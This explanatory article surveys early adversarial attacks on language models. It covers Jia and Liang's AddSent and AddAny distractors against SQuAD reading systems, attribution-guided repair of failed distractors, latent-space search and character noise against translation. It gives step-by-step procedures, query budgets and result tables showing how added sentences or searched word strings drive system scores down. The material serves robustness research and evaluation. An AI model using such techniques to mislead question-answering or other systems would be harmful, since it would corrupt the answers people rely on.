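# Early adversarial examples in text: distractor sentences, latent-space search and character noise

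## Adversarial examples in text: the tasks, the scores and the basic terms

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a machine learning system err where a person would still answer correctly. The term comes from image recognition. In 2017 and 2018, three groups of researchers searched for such inputs in language without looking inside the systems they tested. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added distractors to the passages of a reading test. A distractor is text that may mislead a system but doesn't change the correct answer. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), Zhao, Dua and Singh searched a generative model's latent space, the space of number vectors from which the model produces sentences, for fluent sentences that change a classifier's answer. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural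 Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk gave translation systems misspelled and scrambled text.

### From images to text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried. In one set of pictures the changes were hard to see, and the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. A classifier of handwritten digits got every digit wrong after adversarial changes, but still got about half right after much stronger random noise that made the digits hardly readable. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

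A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the cost function, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error, and η is the resulting change to the whole image. In the best-known example ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The small effects of these changes add up because an image has so many pixels.

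Szegedy and colleagues stated the assumption behind this work, that a change too small to see does not normally alter what an image shows. Researchers therefore don't have to check whether an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda.

Text offers no such guarantee, because it consists of separate symbols and no word lies 0.007 away from "film". Zhao and colleagues write that imperceptible noise is impossible in text, and that most edits to a sentence may not even leave it grammatical. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps both, but a reader who knows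 Shakespeare would suspect tampering. They conclude that an adversarial example in text has to meet some mix of four conditions (same meaning, sound grammar, overlap with the original, no cause for suspicion), and that the right mix depends on the use. For example, a plagiarist who wants to get past a checker needs good grammar, while someone who shares an illegally copied document may not care if readers notice the changes.

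### Three tasks

Jia and Liang studied reading comprehension using the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 questions. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the paragraph mentions water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity". A system receives the paragraph and the question and has to pick out the span. It could take a shortcut by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and choosing a phrase of the right type from it, such as a name for a "who" question. Jia and Liang cite earlier work arguing that such heuristics could answer many of the questions.

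One of the tasks Zhao and colleagues used was textual entailment, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Their data came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected the pairs by showing crowdworkers captions of photographs without the photographs. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. The usual score is the percentage of pairs that a system labels correctly.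 People sometimes disagree about the labels, though. When four more people judged about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five opinions agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. This disagreement can make it hard to tell whether a label still holds after someone slightly alters a hypothesis.

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, trained on pairs of translated sentences, to translate a sentence from one language into another. Belinkov and Bisk translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Zhao and colleagues also tried their search on an English-to-German system.

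### Two scores: F1 and BLEU

Reading systems often give an answer that is partly right, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored them by word overlap. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the prediction. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system predicts "Elway". Precision is 1, because the one predicted word is right. Recall is 0.5, because one of the two correct words is missing. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, which researchers usually write as 67 out of 100. The answer "Jeff Dean" would score 0. The scoring ignores punctuation and articles. If several people have supplied a correct answer, the prediction is scored against the closest one. The system's final score is the average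 over all questions.

People do not reach 100 on this measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the others as correct, and got a human F1 of 86.8 on the test questions. Most of the mismatches were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Jia and Liang cite a human score of 91.2 on the development questions. When they wrote their paper, the best system scored 84.7, up from 51.0 for the baseline Rajpurkar and colleagues had published a year before. Machines had nearly matched people by that measure, which is why Jia and Liang thought the test worth attacking.

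Translation is harder to score, since a sentence has many good translations. The standard measure for two decades has been BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). For each length from one to four words, it computes the share of word sequences in a system's output that also occur in a human reference translation. A word counts only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so if the output is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", two of the seven words count. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference, because otherwise a fragment like "of the" could score perfectly.

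BLEU's original scale runs from 0 to 1, though many later papers, including Belinkov and Bisk's, multiply the score by 100. The score is not a percentage of correct sentences. In the 2002 experiments, a human translator scored about 26 on the 100-point scale against two references and about 35 against four. BLEU also gives no credit for a synonym or a fair paraphrase, so a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if all the references have "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues expected these mismatches to cancel out over a whole test set and did not trust the score for single sentences.

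Later research has been more critical of BLEU. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) describes it as still widely used, although a 2022 comparison of translation metrics concluded that overlap scores correlate poorly with human ratings and recommended moving beyond them. This weakness is greatest for high-quality translations, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). It probably matters less for spelling errors, where one system's scores are compared on clean and misspelled versions of the same talks and fall by more than half.

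### White-box and black-box methods

The fast gradient sign method needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. A method that uses a system's weights or gradients, as this one does, is called white-box. A black-box method uses only the system's outputs or has no access to the system at all. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) consider black-box attacks more practical because companies seldom publish their models' parameters.

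Between 2016 and 2018, Papernot and colleagues, Samanta and Mehta, Liang and colleagues, Ebrahimi and colleagues, and others built white-box attacks on text. These attacks used gradients or related techniques to find the best words or letters to change. Researchers still run tests with gradient-guided swaps like those in HotFlip, the method from Ebrahimi and colleagues, but *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that the resulting text tends to be nonsensical.

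### Adversarial accuracy, validity and closeness

Jia and Liang set out their evaluation in general terms. An example is a triple (p, q, a): a paragraph, a question and the correct answer. A system f reads p and q and predicts an answer, and v is the F1 score of that prediction. Ordinary accuracy is the average of v over a test set D:

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ v((p, q, a), f)

An adversary A is any procedure that takes an example, and optionally the system as well, and returns a new example (p′, q′, a′). Adversarial accuracy is the average score on what the adversary returns:

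Adv(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Adversarial accuracy is always measured against a particular adversary. An adversary that returned every example unchanged would not affect the score, so a high adversarial accuracy may only mean that the adversary was weak.

A low score can also mislead, so Jia and Liang impose two requirements. The new example must be valid, meaning that a person would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. If an adversary added a second, equally good answer to the paragraph, scores would fall without revealing a weakness in the model. The new example must also be close to the original, because otherwise the adversary could substitute a harder question. They define "close" only loosely, and each kind of attack needs its own measure, such as the number of edited letters or, for Zhao and colleagues, the distance between two vectors in the latent space.

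In practice, adversarial examples are often invalid. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, and asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". One attack turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues enforced meaning and grammar more strictly, that attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

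A larger survey found the same problem to a lesser degree. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed texts from nine word-replacement attacks to 378 people, who gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. The same people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks themselves account for about 17 points. People still chose the right label 87.5% of the time for the best attack, but only 55.4% of the time for the worst two, hardly better than guessing between positive and negative. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rather than programs changed the words, with instructions to keep the sentiment, but only 58% of the versions that fooled the classifier kept it.

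### Oversensitivity and overstability

An image classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise is oversensitive: the meaning has stayed the same and the output has not. A translation system that produces nonsense because two letters have changed places has the same fault. Jia and Liang were after the opposite one, which they call overstability, where a system gives the same answer although the meaning has changed. They illustrate it with two sentences:

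- Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880.
- Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881.

The sentences differ in two words and concern different people in different years. If the sentence about Tadakatsu is added to a paragraph from which a reader can tell that Tesla went to Prague, a system that treats the second sentence as though it were the first will answer "Chicago" when asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880.

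Jia and Liang describe the system as too stable because it responds to the added sentence as it would to one that really answered the question. The label can be confusing because the system's answer changed from Prague to Chicago while the correct answer stayed the same, which resembles oversensitivity.

Jia and Liang also had a practical reason for this approach. The closest counterpart in language to invisible noise would be a paraphrase, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. But programs that paraphrase reliably were hard to build, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang made use of this by altering the meaning on purpose in a new sentence and leaving the original paragraph unchanged.

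## Distracting sentences written by rule: AddSent

Jia and Liang wrote a procedure called AddSent to produce many sentences like the one about Tadakatsu. It takes a question from SQuAD, turns it into a statement about something else and puts that statement at the end of the paragraph. The altered example is valid as long as the new sentence doesn't supply a second answer.

Jia and Liang call the choice to put the distractor at the end of the paragraph "somewhat arbitrary". It could also go at the beginning, but readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic. Putting it in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to and so change the meaning of the original text.

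### From question to distractor in four steps

Jia and Liang's worked example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step changes the meaning of the question, so that a statement built from it won't answer the original. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. It replaces names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The program uses the nearest word with the same part of speech as the original, or simply the nearest word if none of the 100 nearest qualifies. In the example, "domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", so the question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, AddSent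 stops and returns the original example.

The program then chooses a fake answer by sorting the correct answer into one of 26 types. Most of these are labels that the language-analysis software Stanford CoreNLP gives to names and parts of speech, but Jia and Liang added a few of their own, such as abbreviations. They chose one fake answer by hand for each type, so a person's name always becomes "Jeff Dean". CoreNLP labelled the correct answer to the ABC question as a proper noun but did not recognise it as a person, place or other named entity, so the program replaced it with the fake answer for that type, "Central Park".

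In the third step about 50 handwritten rules turn the question and the fake answer into a statement. Each rule applies to one grammatical pattern. The ABC question fits the pattern "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?", which the rule rewrites as "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". With "NBC division" as the noun phrase and "handles foreign television distribution" as the verb phrase, the result is:

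- The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.

This sentence is grammatical, but many are not, because the rules don't cover every construction and CoreNLP sometimes parses a sentence incorrectly. So in the last step, five crowdworkers independently correct the raw sentence, producing up to five versions. Three other crowdworkers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. Sometimes no version remains, and AddSent again returns the original example.

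The finished sentences range from plausible to odd. One SQuAD question asks for the date of the Super Bowl, which the paragraph gives as February 7, 2016. The distractor is "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th, 1991." Another question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. One system, BiDAF Ensemble, correctly answered "John Elway" from the original paragraph, but switched to "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

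This recipe targets the shortcut of matching question words and answer types, which Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, had described a few months earlier. Asked when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, for example, a system only has to find a date next to "St. Kazimierz Church". Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple system on this principle. It gives every possible answer span a score with two parts:

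score(span) = type score + context score

The type score measures how well the span fits the kind of answer the question calls for. The context score rises with the number of question words within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. FastQA, a somewhat more capable system, compares the question with the paragraph only through features that mark shared or similar words. It performed about as well as far more elaborate systems.

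An AddSent distractor does well on both parts of this score. "Central Park" has the right grammatical type, and the words around it include "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution", four of the six words that follow "What" in the question. The GloVe step may also help, because FastQA and similar systems represent words as GloVe vectors, and swapping a name for its nearest neighbour changes their input less than swapping it for a random name.

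### The worst of several sentences, or one at random

AddSent runs the system under test on every approved version of the distractor and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If s₁ to s₅ are the approved sentences and p + sᵢ is the paragraph with one of them added, the system's score on that question is

minᵢ v((p + sᵢ, q, a), f)

where v is again the F1 score of the system's answer. This is a black-box method that needs at most five queries per question. Jia and Liang also tested a variant, AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence at random. It needs no access to the system at all, so every system faces the same distractors.

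The published data suggest how often the procedure fails to find a distractor. Jia and Liang tested 1,000 questions. A copy of the data on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, contains 3,560 rows for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, with altered and unaltered examples mixed together. If both files include all 1,000 originals, 787 questions have at least one approved distractor, with an average of just over three altered versions each. The other 213 have none, so their paragraphs were left unchanged.

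### Sixteen systems

Jia and Liang drew their 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set because the test set isn't public. While designing AddSent, they worked with only four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. (An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a system.) They then ran AddSent on twelve other published systems to check that it did not depend on quirks of the first four.

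AddSent cut every system's score by nearly half or more, lowering the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. The table gives some of Jia and Liang's results.

| System | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
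| Logistic regression baseline | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The average score fell to 31.3 for the four systems used in development and to about 38 for the other twelve. AddSent may therefore be slightly more effective against the first four, but it works on all of them. Sentences that Jia and Liang selected to fool one system also tended to fool the others.

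The AddOneSent column is perhaps more striking, because a random distractor written without any knowledge of the system still lowers the average by 28.8 points, about three quarters of the drop under AddSent. Querying the system makes the attack more effective, but the distractors cause most of the drop without it.

These averages include the 213 questions that received no distractor. If the systems scored about 75 on those, as they did overall, their AddSent score on the remaining 787 was around 26.

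Among the neural systems, high scores on the original paragraphs poorly predicted scores under AddSent. BiDAF's ensemble beat the Dynamic Chunk Reader by more than ten points on the original paragraphs but lost to it on the altered ones. Match-LSTM's single version led the much simpler logistic regression baseline by 21 points on the original paragraphs but by only about four under AddSent. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, about six points above the next best system. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer linking distant parts of the paragraph helps Mnemonic Reader gather all the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this by removing the layer.

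### Why people seem to do worse than they do

To check whether the distractors also misled people, Jia and Liang asked crowdworkers questions about the original and altered paragraphs, which they answered by copying a phrase from the text. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Human F1 fell from 92.6 on the original paragraphs to 79.5 on AddSent.

Most of that loss comes from the scoring rule. AddSent counts only the worst result across the different versions of a paragraph, and people make occasional mistakes on any text. Suppose each panel of three people gets 5% of questions wrong through inattention, and five panels answer the same question. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one panel errs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Measured accuracy would drop from 95% to 77% even if all five panels read the same unaltered paragraph. The effect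 in the experiment was probably smaller, because most questions had fewer than five versions and different panels tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

A trained reading system doesn't have such lapses. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so its answers vary only because the distractors do. AddOneSent allows a fairer comparison because people answer each question only once. Their score falls by 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2, while the systems' scores fall by 28.8 points on average.

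Jia and Liang also looked at questions that a person or system had answered correctly before the distractor was added and incorrectly afterward. The wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time for their four main systems and 27.3% of the time for people. Nearly three quarters of the human errors therefore had no visible connection to the distractor.

A few of the systems' answers came only partly from the distractor. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, and sometimes the predicted start stayed in the original text while the end moved into the distractor. The resulting answer could run over several sentences. In 5.0% of the failures of BiDAF's single version, the answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set. Match-LSTM works similarly but has a built-in rule against very long answers.

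### Checking the distractors by hand

Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble to see whether the crowdworkers had let bad sentences through. Only one distractor could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning almost unchanged. Seven had small grammatical mistakes, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", but none was hard to understand.

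One invalid example in 100 compares very well with the word-replacement attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues examined, where people gave more than a quarter of the altered texts a new label. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%, but even that could explain only a small part of the systems' losses. AddSent can keep its examples valid more easily than those attacks because it can freely change the meaning of the sentence it adds and leaves the original evidence in place. It also relies on people to remove the failures.

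The same 100 examples show what kinds of changes the systems missed. In 75, the distractor had a different name from the question, in 33 it contained an antonym, and in 17 it had a different number or date. Some had more than one change. In seven, the crowdworkers had made other changes while correcting the sentence. One question asked how Kenya curbs corruption. The distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the system answered "corruption".

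### When the distractors fail

Question length helps explain why a distractor works in some cases and not others. Of the questions that BiDAF's ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong once the distractor was added. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a long question, many other words remain, so the distractor still resembles the question closely. If a short question loses its one important word, the distractor may have almost nothing to do with it.

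The wording of the original paragraph matters too. Jia and Liang found that 41.5% of the questions the same system still answered correctly shared an exact 4-gram (four consecutive words) with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the questions it failed on.

Both results would be expected if the systems mostly choose the sentence that shares the most words with the question. They would then find the true answer when its sentence repeats the question's wording or when the distractor has lost too much of that wording. But these are only correlations, and short questions, for example, may also be easier to answer for other reasons.

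### Which words of the question the systems used

More direct evidence came the next year from Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* They used a white-box method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word of a question contributes to a system's answer. The method compares the full question with an empty one and adds up the gradients along the way from one to the other:

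IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the probability that the system assigns to its answer, x is the question as the system receives it, and x′ is the empty question. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from x′ to x. The value for word i is its attribution, which is large if changes to that word along this path raise the probability a lot. The words' attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference the question makes to the probability.

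Mudrakarta and colleagues first applied the method to systems that answer questions about pictures and tables. One picture system correctly answered "very" when they asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. "Symmetrical" had a low attribution, and when they replaced it with "spherical", the answer was still "very". The system kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. It kept 44% of its accuracy with no question at all, since it could often guess a likely answer from the picture.

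The overstability that Jia and Liang had found in reading tests also appeared in a system that answers questions about tables. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?" the system selected the first row, which was correct only because the rows were in order of rank. When Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the tables, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

For reading comprehension, they analysed a newer system with an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD, about the same as the best score when Jia and Liang wrote. In a sample of 100 AddSent examples, they found two situations in which the distractor succeeded. Some distractors changed a question word to which the system gave little weight. For example, "Super" had a low attribution in a question about whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the answer. Other distractors contained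 a content word from the question that was missing from the original paragraph, such as "hotel" in a question about where the Panthers stayed.

A distractor tended to fail when it lacked a word from the question that had a high attribution. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high attribution. A distractor about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the answer, but a version that kept "Australia" did.

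Mudrakarta and colleagues then tested this explanation on 1,000 pairs of questions and distractors for which the system had originally answered correctly. The distractors changed the answer in 508 cases. When the distractor lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% in the remaining cases. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but the attributions explain only part of the outcome, since many attacks failed even when no such word was missing.

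They also used the attributions to repair failed attacks. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", AddSent had added a sentence that made Jeff Dean the mayor of Bracco, which had no effect. Changing Bracco to Melfi fooled the system. Such repairs bring the distractor closer to a real answer, so the validity of each one needs checking again. The Melfi sentence is still valid as a distractor because a mayor is not a count. In another repaired example, Abhisit Vejjajiva is "chief minister" of the country of Chicago, while the question asks which country he was prime minister of. Some readers might be unsure whether that sentence answers the question.

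Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened questions by repeatedly removing the least important words as long as the system's answer stayed the same. The SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did". The system still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, a little over two words were enough to preserve the answer. People scored 31.7 F1 with the shortened questions, against 80.6 with the full ones.

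This doesn't prove that the system ignores the rest of a complete question. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because training had not taught the system to be unsure when a question makes no sense. When they trained it further to be uncertain about such fragments, it needed about five words instead of two, and its accuracy on normal questions did not suffer. The original behaviour therefore came at least partly from the training.

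### What follows about understanding

Jia and Liang tested whether a high SQuAD score meant that a system understood what it read, and their results show that it didn't have to. A reader who understands the question about ABC knows that a statement about NBC does not answer it, but the systems often missed this distinction. The source of the systems' wrong answers, the effects of wording and the attributions all suggest that the systems relied heavily on matching words and answer types. Such matching rarely causes errors on ordinary SQuAD questions, because the sentence that most resembles the question usually contains the answer.

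The result is weaker evidence about what such systems could learn. Every SQuAD question has an answer in its paragraph, so a system trained on the dataset never has to reject a paragraph that merely looks relevant. It also has little need to use the word "Super" if the paragraph mentions only one kind of bowl. Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore name better training data and a design that makes systems use more of the question as possible remedies. Jia and Liang tried retraining, with limited success.

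People may also have had an advantage over the systems because they could tell that the added sentence didn't belong. A reader who finds a sentence about an NBC division of Central Park at the end of an article on ABC may dismiss it without comparing it closely with the question. Recognising an irrelevant sentence is arguably part of understanding a text, but it is a different skill from noticing that "foreign" has replaced "domestic", and the human scores don't separate the two.

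AddSent tests only a few kinds of difference in meaning. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang addressed this limitation in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced a second version of SQuAD with questions that have no answer in the paragraph. They compared questions written by people with questions made by swapping names, numbers and antonyms, much as AddSent does, and found that the human questions were much more varied. A system that learned to catch every swap could still fail on other differences in meaning.

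### Later systems on the same test

The sixteen systems also predate the practice of pretraining language models on large amounts of general text and then adapting them to tasks such as SQuAD. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compared two pretrained models with the ReasoNet ensemble, which was the best of the sixteen on ordinary questions. ReasoNet scored 39 on AddSent, while BERT, from 2018, scored 64 and XLNet, from 2019, scored 69. On AddOneSent the three scores were 50, 72 and 77. The error, measured as the distance from 100, halved on both tests in two years, but XLNet still scored 20 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions, where it scored 89.

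Bowman complained that researchers kept citing the 2017 figures as if they described the latest systems. One prize-winning paper from 2020 used them to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". Bowman thought this was harmful because researchers who understate what systems can do lose credibility and leave people unprepared for the systems' effects.

The improvement seems to have accompanied general progress on SQuAD. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran AddSent on more than 100 systems submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. Systems that scored one point higher on ordinary F1 scored about 1.5 points higher on AddSent, on average. Ordinary F1 therefore helps predict robustness when systems differ widely, although it was a poor guide to how the sixteen systems of 2017 ranked on AddSent. But a linear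 fit explained only 73% of the variation in AddSent scores, compared with 89% to 99% for scores on new, unaltered questions about texts from Wikipedia, a newspaper, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

More recent figures can be hard to compare because not everyone applies the worst-of-several rule. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA, a pretrained model from 2020 with 110 million parameters. Before training on distractors, it gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of the AddSent examples. But they appear to have averaged over all 3,560 rows of the published file, which include the unaltered examples, so the drop looks smaller than it would under Jia and Liang's rule.

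A single sentence selected for difficulty can still cause large losses in much newer models. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 19 to 32 percentage points for nine open models on medical questions.

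## Distracting words found by search: AddAny

AddSent depends on handwritten rules and on people who correct its sentences. Jia and Liang also built AddAny, which needs neither. It adds ten English words to the end of the paragraph, without regard to grammar, and chooses them by trial and error on the system under test.

### The search

AddAny starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. It then visits the ten positions in random order and does the following at each:

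1. It collects candidates: 20 new random words from the common list and every word of the question.
2. It tries each candidate in that position, leaving the other nine words as they are, and runs the system on the paragraph with the resulting string at the end.
3. It keeps the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1, a measure explained below.

Each pass covers all ten positions. The search stops as soon as the system's top answer has an F1 of 0. If this hasn't happened after three passes, AddAny draws four more random strings and makes up to three further passes over all five strings.

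*Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (Nizar and Kobren, 2020) gives an example from a search of this kind against BERT. BERT had correctly answered "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre" to the question "What theatre was the best example of 'Polish monumental theatre'". After the search added "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main", BERT's answer changed to "land main", the only two of the ten added words that don't come from the question.

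For a question of ten different words, the search takes 5,400 queries if it never stops early, while AddSent needs at most five. Each position has 30 candidates, so a pass over ten positions takes 300 queries. The first three passes take 900 queries, and the last three, which cover five strings, take 3 × 5 × 300 = 4,500. Jia and Liang tested only 1,000 questions partly because the search needs so many queries.

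The 1,000 common words alone can fill ten positions in 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways, so 5,400 attempts cover a tiny fraction of the possible strings. AddAny can succeed with so few attempts only because it can detect small improvements and build on them.

### Why the search needs probabilities

To recognise small improvements, AddAny needs the probability that the system gives to each possible answer. It uses them to compute the expected F1:

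E[F1] = Σ_b P(b | p + s, q) · F1(b, a)

Here p is the paragraph, s the added string, q the question and a the correct answer. The sum runs over every answer b that the system could give.

Suppose the correct answer is "Prague", and the system gives it a probability of 0.90 and divides the rest among answers that don't contain that word. One candidate word lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.85 and another lowers it to 0.70. "Prague" is still the top answer with either candidate, so the F1 of the top answer stays at 1 and can't be used to choose between them. The expected F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.85 with the first candidate and to 0.70 with the second, so AddAny keeps the second. After enough such steps, another answer may become more probable than "Prague".

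The F1 of the top answer is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same through most word changes and then jumps. A search guided by it would mostly change words at random until it happened on a jump.

AddAny therefore needs more access to a model than AddSent, which needs only the model's answers. It is still a black-box method, although Nizar and Kobren call it white-box. Jia and Liang ran AddAny only on the four systems they had worked with from the start, because some of the twelve they had kept for later testing didn't provide probabilities.

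### Results on four systems

The table gives the F1 scores of those four systems. AddCommon is a variant of AddAny that uses only common words as candidates and takes none from the question.

| | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
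| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 |

AddAny lowers the four systems' average score to 6.7, a small fraction of the original, compared with 31.3 for AddSent. Part of this difference arises because AddSent apparently left the paragraphs for 213 questions unchanged. If the systems kept their usual average on those questions, AddSent lowered their average on the rest to about 19, which would account for roughly half of the gap.

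Pretraining helped against AddSent but not against AddAny. When Nizar and Kobren ran AddAny on BERT, BERT's F1 fell from 89.9 to 5.9, about the same level as the systems of 2017. Few others have repeated the test. In *QAInfomax*, Yeh and Chen (2019) compared their system with earlier ones only on AddSent and AddOneSent, because most earlier work did not report AddAny or AddCommon scores.

### What common words can do alone

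The evidence from AddSent suggested that the systems look for text that shares words with the question. AddCommon tests whether a distractor can succeed when it is built only from a list of common words, which may happen to include some of the question's words. It lowers the average score by about 30 points, compared with 69 for AddAny, so the question's words account for more than half of AddAny's effect. But overlap with the question can't be the whole explanation, because common words alone lower the score about as much as a random AddSent sentence does.

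The ensembles lost six to eight points less than the single systems under AddCommon, but not consistently less under AddAny. This may be because common words often trigger a peculiarity of one trained copy, which the other copies in an ensemble outvote, while words from the question mislead all the copies.

Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated the ingredients further. They adapted AddAny to multiple-choice questions about film plots and tested two kinds of network on 200 questions. Ten added words barely mattered before any search, lowering accuracy by about half a point at most. After two passes, the accuracy of the convolutional network had fallen from 76.9% to:

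- 73.4% with common words only
- 57.4% when the candidates also included the question's words
- 13.6% when they also included words from the wrong answers

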